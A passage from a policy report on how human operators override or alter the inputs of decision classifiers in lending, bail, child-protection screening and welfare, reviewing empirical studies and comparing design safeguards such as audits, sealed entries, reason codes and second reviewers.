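Removing inputs may be a better choice when operators alter the data. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Niehaus and colleagues of poverty programmes run by corruptible officials. In that study, adding indicators of poverty could make a programme worse at reaching poor people, because eligibility became harder to verify. A shorter form has fewer fields for an operator to edit and an auditor to check.

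#### Collect a clean sample

The most reliable repair is to have someone with no stake in the output use outside evidence to enter the inputs for a random sample of cases. The bank should choose the cases after officers have finished with them, so that officers can't take extra care with them.

Training a model entirely on such cases is expensive and slow. To measure a default rate of about 8% to within 0.7 percentage points, the difference that retyping made in the example, the bank needs about 5,800 loans. At 60 euros per audit, auditing them costs about 350,000 euros. The bank also has to wait a year to see which borrowers default.

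The bank can learn about the inputs much sooner and more cheaply. If 30% of entries are altered, auditing 1,000 files would cost 60,000 euros and estimate that share to within about three percentage points. The bank can then train on all its loans and use the audited files to estimate how much the recorded figures usually differ from the honest ones. It should keep some audited files out of training and use them to test the finished model.

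An audit can't show whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. If it made 500 such loans and 12% defaulted at a cost of 5,000 euros each, it would lose 300,000 euros, less the interest from those who repaid. A default can also do lasting harm to the borrower, so the bank should keep these loans small and exclude anyone who clearly can't afford one.

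## Choosing how much freedom operators have over inputs and overrides

Repairing altered data is slow and expensive, so a bank would rather its loan officers didn't alter it. The bank can take away their control over the inputs, give them an easier way to disagree openly with the classifier, or accept that experienced staff will work around the system and let them.

### The case for each policy

People who want to lock the inputs and forbid overrides argue that organisations adopt classifiers because human judgment is inconsistent. They say two applicants with the same finances should get the same answer, whichever officer handles the application. Developers can find and correct a model's mistake for everybody, whereas an officer's exception helps only the customers that officer favours. The policy depends on the inputs really being locked, because officers at the European bank that forbade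 overrides were still allowed to edit the figures, and did so.

Supporters of easy, open overrides point out that the model has only the fields on the form, while the officer has met the applicant and may know that a contract is about to end. An easy override lets the officer use that knowledge, shows the developers where the model fails, and lets somebody step in when the software breaks.

Frontline staff are the main defenders of informal discretion. They think that no rule written at headquarters can foresee every family or patient, and that services run because experienced people adapt the rules. They also think that managers can count formal overrides and press staff to make fewer, and that an override puts a client's troubles on file, where someone may later use them against the client. Managers at NHS Direct forbade nurses to choose a less urgent recommendation, so the nurses could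 avoid sending an ambulance to a caller with indigestion only by picking another guideline. But an organisation that ignores informal discretion can't find out whether its staff are using it well or badly.

### How often an operator has to be right

When an officer and a model disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, overrides improve decisions when officers are right more than half the time. The costs are rarely equal, though, and in general

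share of overrides that must be right = loss from a wrong one / (loss from a wrong one + gain from a right one)

Suppose a bank earns 600 euros on a loan that the customer repays and loses 5,000 on a default. For the bank to break even on rejected applicants whom an officer approves, the officer has to be right 5,000 / 5,600 of the time, or about 89%. An officer who is right about four in five of them would still lose the bank money.

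In child protection, a needless visit usually does less harm than missed abuse. A screener can therefore justify investigating low-scoring families even if the visits fairly often prove needless, but should be nearly certain before dismissing a high-scoring report. An organisation may reasonably make low scores easier to override than high ones.

### Bail judges who mostly did worse than the algorithm

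The evidence least favorable to overrides comes from a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where judges decide which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Judges overruled it for 12% of the defendants it would have released and 54% of those it would have detained, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

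A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one because more people are free to misbehave. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 100 of 140 defendants and 18 of them miss court or are rearrested, the researchers compare that group with the 100 defendants the algorithm rated safest. Some of those 100 stayed in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But because the court assigns judges more or less at random, different judges see similar defendants, and the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from judges who released more people.

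On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the remaining 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they can't easily defend the result by saying they had other aims.

Restricting overrides to the best judges would require identifying them, which is hard. Judges vary widely in how often they follow algorithmic recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. But Angelova and colleagues found that better and worse judges overrode the algorithm equally often, and for defendants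 with similar recorded characteristics, so a low override rate doesn't indicate skill.

An officer's track record also builds up slowly. If about 10% of the loans an officer approves by override will default, the bank needs roughly 216 such loans to measure that officer's default rate to within four percentage points. At ten overrides a year, that takes more than 20 years. A bank can more realistically judge its officers as a group, or judge the reasons they give.

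The reasons for an override seem to matter. In a survey, the better judges said they considered mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They were also less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct very well. After judges heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates barely changed.

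### Call screeners who noticed a broken score

Staff in Allegheny County looked better in an unplanned test. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool showed staff the wrong score for many families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

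When the tool displayed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second, so the screeners' suspicions seem to have been well founded. Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families the tool flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

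The fault was not random. A zero is an error only for a family that has something on file, and staff could still open those files. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later version of the study by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, adjusted for the month, the type of allegation and the individual call worker. It reached much the same conclusion, but also found a slight tendency to follow the tool when dismissing a report required a supervisor's approval. Both versions show that people with access to the records can spot a malfunctioning tool, but not that they can outperform a working one.

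*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
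| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The 20-point gap depends partly on the cut-off. The researchers tried cut-offs from 10 to 20, and 15 gave the second-largest gap, but staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off. Staff already had a gap of 11.3 points on their own, so most of the benefit is relative to a policy that the county never used.

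A smaller gap also doesn't prove that staff chose the right children. The tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, such as whether a child would enter foster care. Staff told the researchers that they were instead judging whether the child was in danger now, and that the tool didn't properly account for the current allegation. One caseworker wanted to dismiss a report with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody.

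### A field experiment with real families

The best evidence that people can add something to a score comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random half or so of the households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. They didn't have to look at the score and weren't penalised for ignoring it, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

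Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. The teams investigated different families, apparently because the score saved them from searching old records and let them concentrate on the new allegation. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring ones.

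No families were left to the tool alone, so the trial's only direct comparison is between people who had a score and people who didn't. Grimon and Mills estimated that the teams also did better than the tool would have done alone, but that estimate relies on modelling rather than randomisation.

The judges and the social workers had different jobs. A bail judge pursues one legal aim, the algorithm directly predicts the outcome relevant to that aim, and the judge usually has little to go on beyond a report. The Colorado teams knew details of the current allegation that the tool lacked, and could argue with each other. Operators are probably more worth listening to when they have good information that the classifier lacks, but these studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

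### Why hidden overrides may be different

In all these studies, people who disagreed with the classifier made a different decision, which a colleague, a court or a researcher could see. Operators who change the inputs may be worse judges than the people in these studies, for several reasons.

- They may have a stake. Nobody paid the bail judges per release, but the European bank's officers earned a bonus on every loan.
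- Editing is so easy that operators may do it when they have only a mild preference.
- They choose cases in which a plausible edit changes the result, and these needn't be the ones the classifier got wrong.
- Nobody asks them for a reason, so nobody can point out that it is a poor one.

On the other hand, a hidden override can draw on excellent information, as when a ward nurse records a confused patient as living alone. The closest direct evidence is the higher default rate on the European bank's retyped loans, but it doesn't show that the bank would have earned more by refusing those customers. No study of hidden overrides is comparable to the one of bail judges, so an organisation shouldn't assume that its staff's secret decisions are as good, or as bad, as their open ones.

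### Design options

#### Inputs from sources the operator doesn't control

An operator can't retype a figure that arrives directly from a bank or a tax office. Colombia moved toward using such direct data for its poverty score, which determines who can get certain social benefits. The government set up a data exchange with 34 public and private databases to verify what people report about themselves, according to Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights group.

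Filling inputs from outside sources and locking them is the most direct way to prevent false entries, but those sources have errors and gaps. Several Allegheny screeners thought the tool overrated poor families because the county has records of public services but not of private therapy. (The county replied that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families.) The tool's faulty scores also came from inputs that no screener had typed. Staff noticed because they could read the underlying records, so an organisation that locks inputs should keep them visible. It should also let operators propose a correction with a supporting document, and keep both the original and proposed values.

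A tool can lock its inputs and still let operators override its output. The two tools in Colorado and Pennsylvania drew on existing records and left the decision to people. This combination removes most opportunities for hidden overrides while still letting operators use what they know.

#### A sealed first entry

When operators have to supply the inputs, the software can store the first version before it shows an output, and accept later changes only with a supporting document. This takes little effort and stops most edits made in response to a refusal, but operators can still shape their first entries to get the output they want.

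Some organisations also ask for the operator's *opinion* before showing the score. This protects independent judgment but may make people reluctant to change their minds. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams reviewed 207 reports. Teams with access to a score were supposed to open it only after their first discussion. The study found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. Teams took scores that matched their view as confirmation, and explained why the tool must be wrong when the scores didn't match. No comparison group saw the score first, so the order may not be the cause. Fogliato and colleagues describe the wider evidence on asking first as mixed.

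In Allegheny County, the caseworker also made a recommendation before running the tool, but a supervisor who could see the score then made the final decision. The tool did affect decisions there. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the investigation rate for families whose correct score put them in the mandatory group rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. Having one person commit to a view and another make the decision may therefore be better than asking the same person to do both.

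#### Short reason codes

A drop-down list of reasons for an override, with "input is wrong", "relevant fact not on the form" and "I disagree with the rule", takes seconds to complete. In the payoff comparison, suppose this reduces the burden of an open override from 4 to 1. If a manager still approves only 80% of overrides, an open override is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to an officer, slightly less than the 7.5 for a hidden one. If no manager has to approve it, an open override is worth 9. A shorter form may therefore achieve little unless the organisation also drops the approval step.

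Officers also override more often when overriding takes less effort. With a burden of 1 and no approval step, an officer will override whenever the outcome is worth more than 1, rather than only when it is worth more than 5. If the officers are like the typical bail judge, many of those extra overrides will be mistakes. Reason codes at least let the bank find out which kinds of reason are reliable. If loans approved because of a "relevant fact not on the form" default 6% of the time and those approved because the officer "knows the customer" default 15% of the time, the bank can add the missing field to the form and stop accepting the second reason.

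Requiring written reasons doesn't always stop people from overriding. Allegheny supervisors had to document why they were dismissing a mandatory case, but they still dismissed such cases for 21.0% of the children concerned, according to Cheng and colleagues. Polish counsellors, by contrast, corrected fewer than 1% of profiles at first. One plausible reason is that the Polish staff could steer the answers, while the Allegheny staff had few inputs to change. Staff may override more often when they can't quietly change the inputs instead.

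#### Freedom from blame for open disagreement

Operators can share the blame for a bad outcome with a classifier only if they followed it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40%. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, as well as the judge's beliefs about the defendant.

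An organisation can reduce that drawback by promising not to discipline anyone who overrides the tool openly and honestly, even if the result is bad, and by investigating bad results just as closely when staff followed the recommendation. In the Colorado trial, staff usually consulted the score when they were free to ignore it, which suggests that they don't need the threat of blame to take a tool seriously.

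Promising not to blame operators for the results of their overrides is risky if they profit from overriding. A loan officer on commission who can't be blamed for defaults will approve almost anyone. But if the bank withholds the commission only from overridden loans, the officer has a new reason to hide the override. It is safer to stop paying by volume altogether. The promise should also not cover false entries or discrimination, so somebody still has to look for patterns in who benefits.

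#### A second reviewer

A bank that wants to keep paying its loan officers by volume can have someone with different incentives check their work. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers, whose pay depended on volume, could approve safer loans alone. Riskier loans went to a risk manager on a fixed salary, who read the documents and made the final decision, usually within a day or two.

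In May 2009, the bank extended this review to more loans. Among loans for 90 to 100% of a home's value, officers could still approve customers rated 5 on their own, but customers with the next worse rating, 6, now needed a risk manager's approval. About 4.4% of the loans rated 5 then defaulted within two years, compared with 2.5% of those rated 6. Before the change, loans rated 6 had not defaulted less often than those rated 5. Berg compared all the newly reviewed categories with the others and estimated that review cut the odds of default by almost 60%. Review reduced defaults about equally for experienced and inexperienced officers' loans, so the risk managers' different incentives are a better explanation than their greater experience.

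The reviewers caught the kind of input this report is about. In one application, the applicant's rental income had been counted twice, and the risk manager refused the loan. Reviewers also used their judgment in applicants' favour. A young couple on temporary contracts got a large mortgage after the risk manager asked for their CVs and saw strong degrees and internships.

The bank does lose customers through review, since risk managers turned down about a fifth of the applications they saw. In a rough calculation, Berg assumes that review halved a 5% default rate by screening out a third of the loans. On those assumptions, the screened-out loans would have defaulted about 10% of the time, four times as often as the rest, so the bank probably didn't lose much by refusing them.

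The rule for choosing which cases to review also creates a cut-off, and officers can edit figures to avoid review. Berg could check for this because the bank had kept the first entries. Sorting loans by those entries instead of the final ones reduced the estimated effect from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, which is consistent with a little manipulation. Similarly, Brown and colleagues found that loan officers inflate ratings when a colleague will check them.

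A bank should therefore use the first entry to decide which cases to review, and add some cases at random. If it reviewed only open overrides, officers would go back to changing the figures to avoid review.

#### Keeping the scoring rule secret

Operators find it harder to aim for a cut-off if they don't know how the score works. The classic example is Colombia's earlier poverty score. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the formula. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using eligibility to win votes. An earlier version of the paper adds that officials lowered some households' scores directly, and that the programmes at stake included health insurance, which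 many families badly needed.

Secrecy can work, but the same case shows that it can fail completely once the formula is released. Even before the release, some local politicians timed household interviews around elections, so secrecy had not prevented every kind of manipulation. Secrecy also makes it harder for operators to understand the tool. Allegheny staff who knew little about theirs formed false beliefs about it, and an operator who doesn't know what a classifier considers can't tell when it has missed something.

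The Colorado trial used a compromise. The list of possible inputs was public and staff knew what the score predicted, but the county and the designers had agreed not to disclose which inputs the final model used. That is a reasonable extra precaution if operators can't edit the inputs, but if they can, the organisation should assume that they will eventually work out the rule.

### Matching the option to the system

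No study has tested these options against each other, so the recommendations below are judgments based on the evidence above. They all assume that the organisation audits some cases against outside evidence and keeps a record of every scoring trial.

| Type of system | Recommended option | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, where operators earn more by approving more | Take figures directly from banks and credit registers, seal the first entry and have a salaried reviewer decide risky cases | Loans just outside the review zone default more often than riskier-looking ones inside it |
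| Child-protection screening, where the score comes from existing records | Lock the inputs but keep them visible, and let staff override with a short reason | Staff follow wrong scores as often as correct ones |
| Welfare interviews and health lines, where operators have to interpret answers | Allow quick open overrides without blame and record a sample of interviews | Overrides stay near zero while staff say in anonymous surveys that they often disagree |
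| Benefits with a public formula and a fixed threshold | Verify inputs against outside databases and give applicants an open appeal | Scores pile up on the eligible side of the threshold |
| Language models that sort letters or applications | Fix the prompt, log every call and let staff overrule the answer directly | Borderline cases have many more calls than clear ones, or staff use a separate chat window |
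| Decisions with one measurable aim, where operators have shown no skill at overriding | Follow the classifier except in listed emergencies, but keep recording what operators would have done | The operators' recorded disagreements start to predict the classifier's mistakes |
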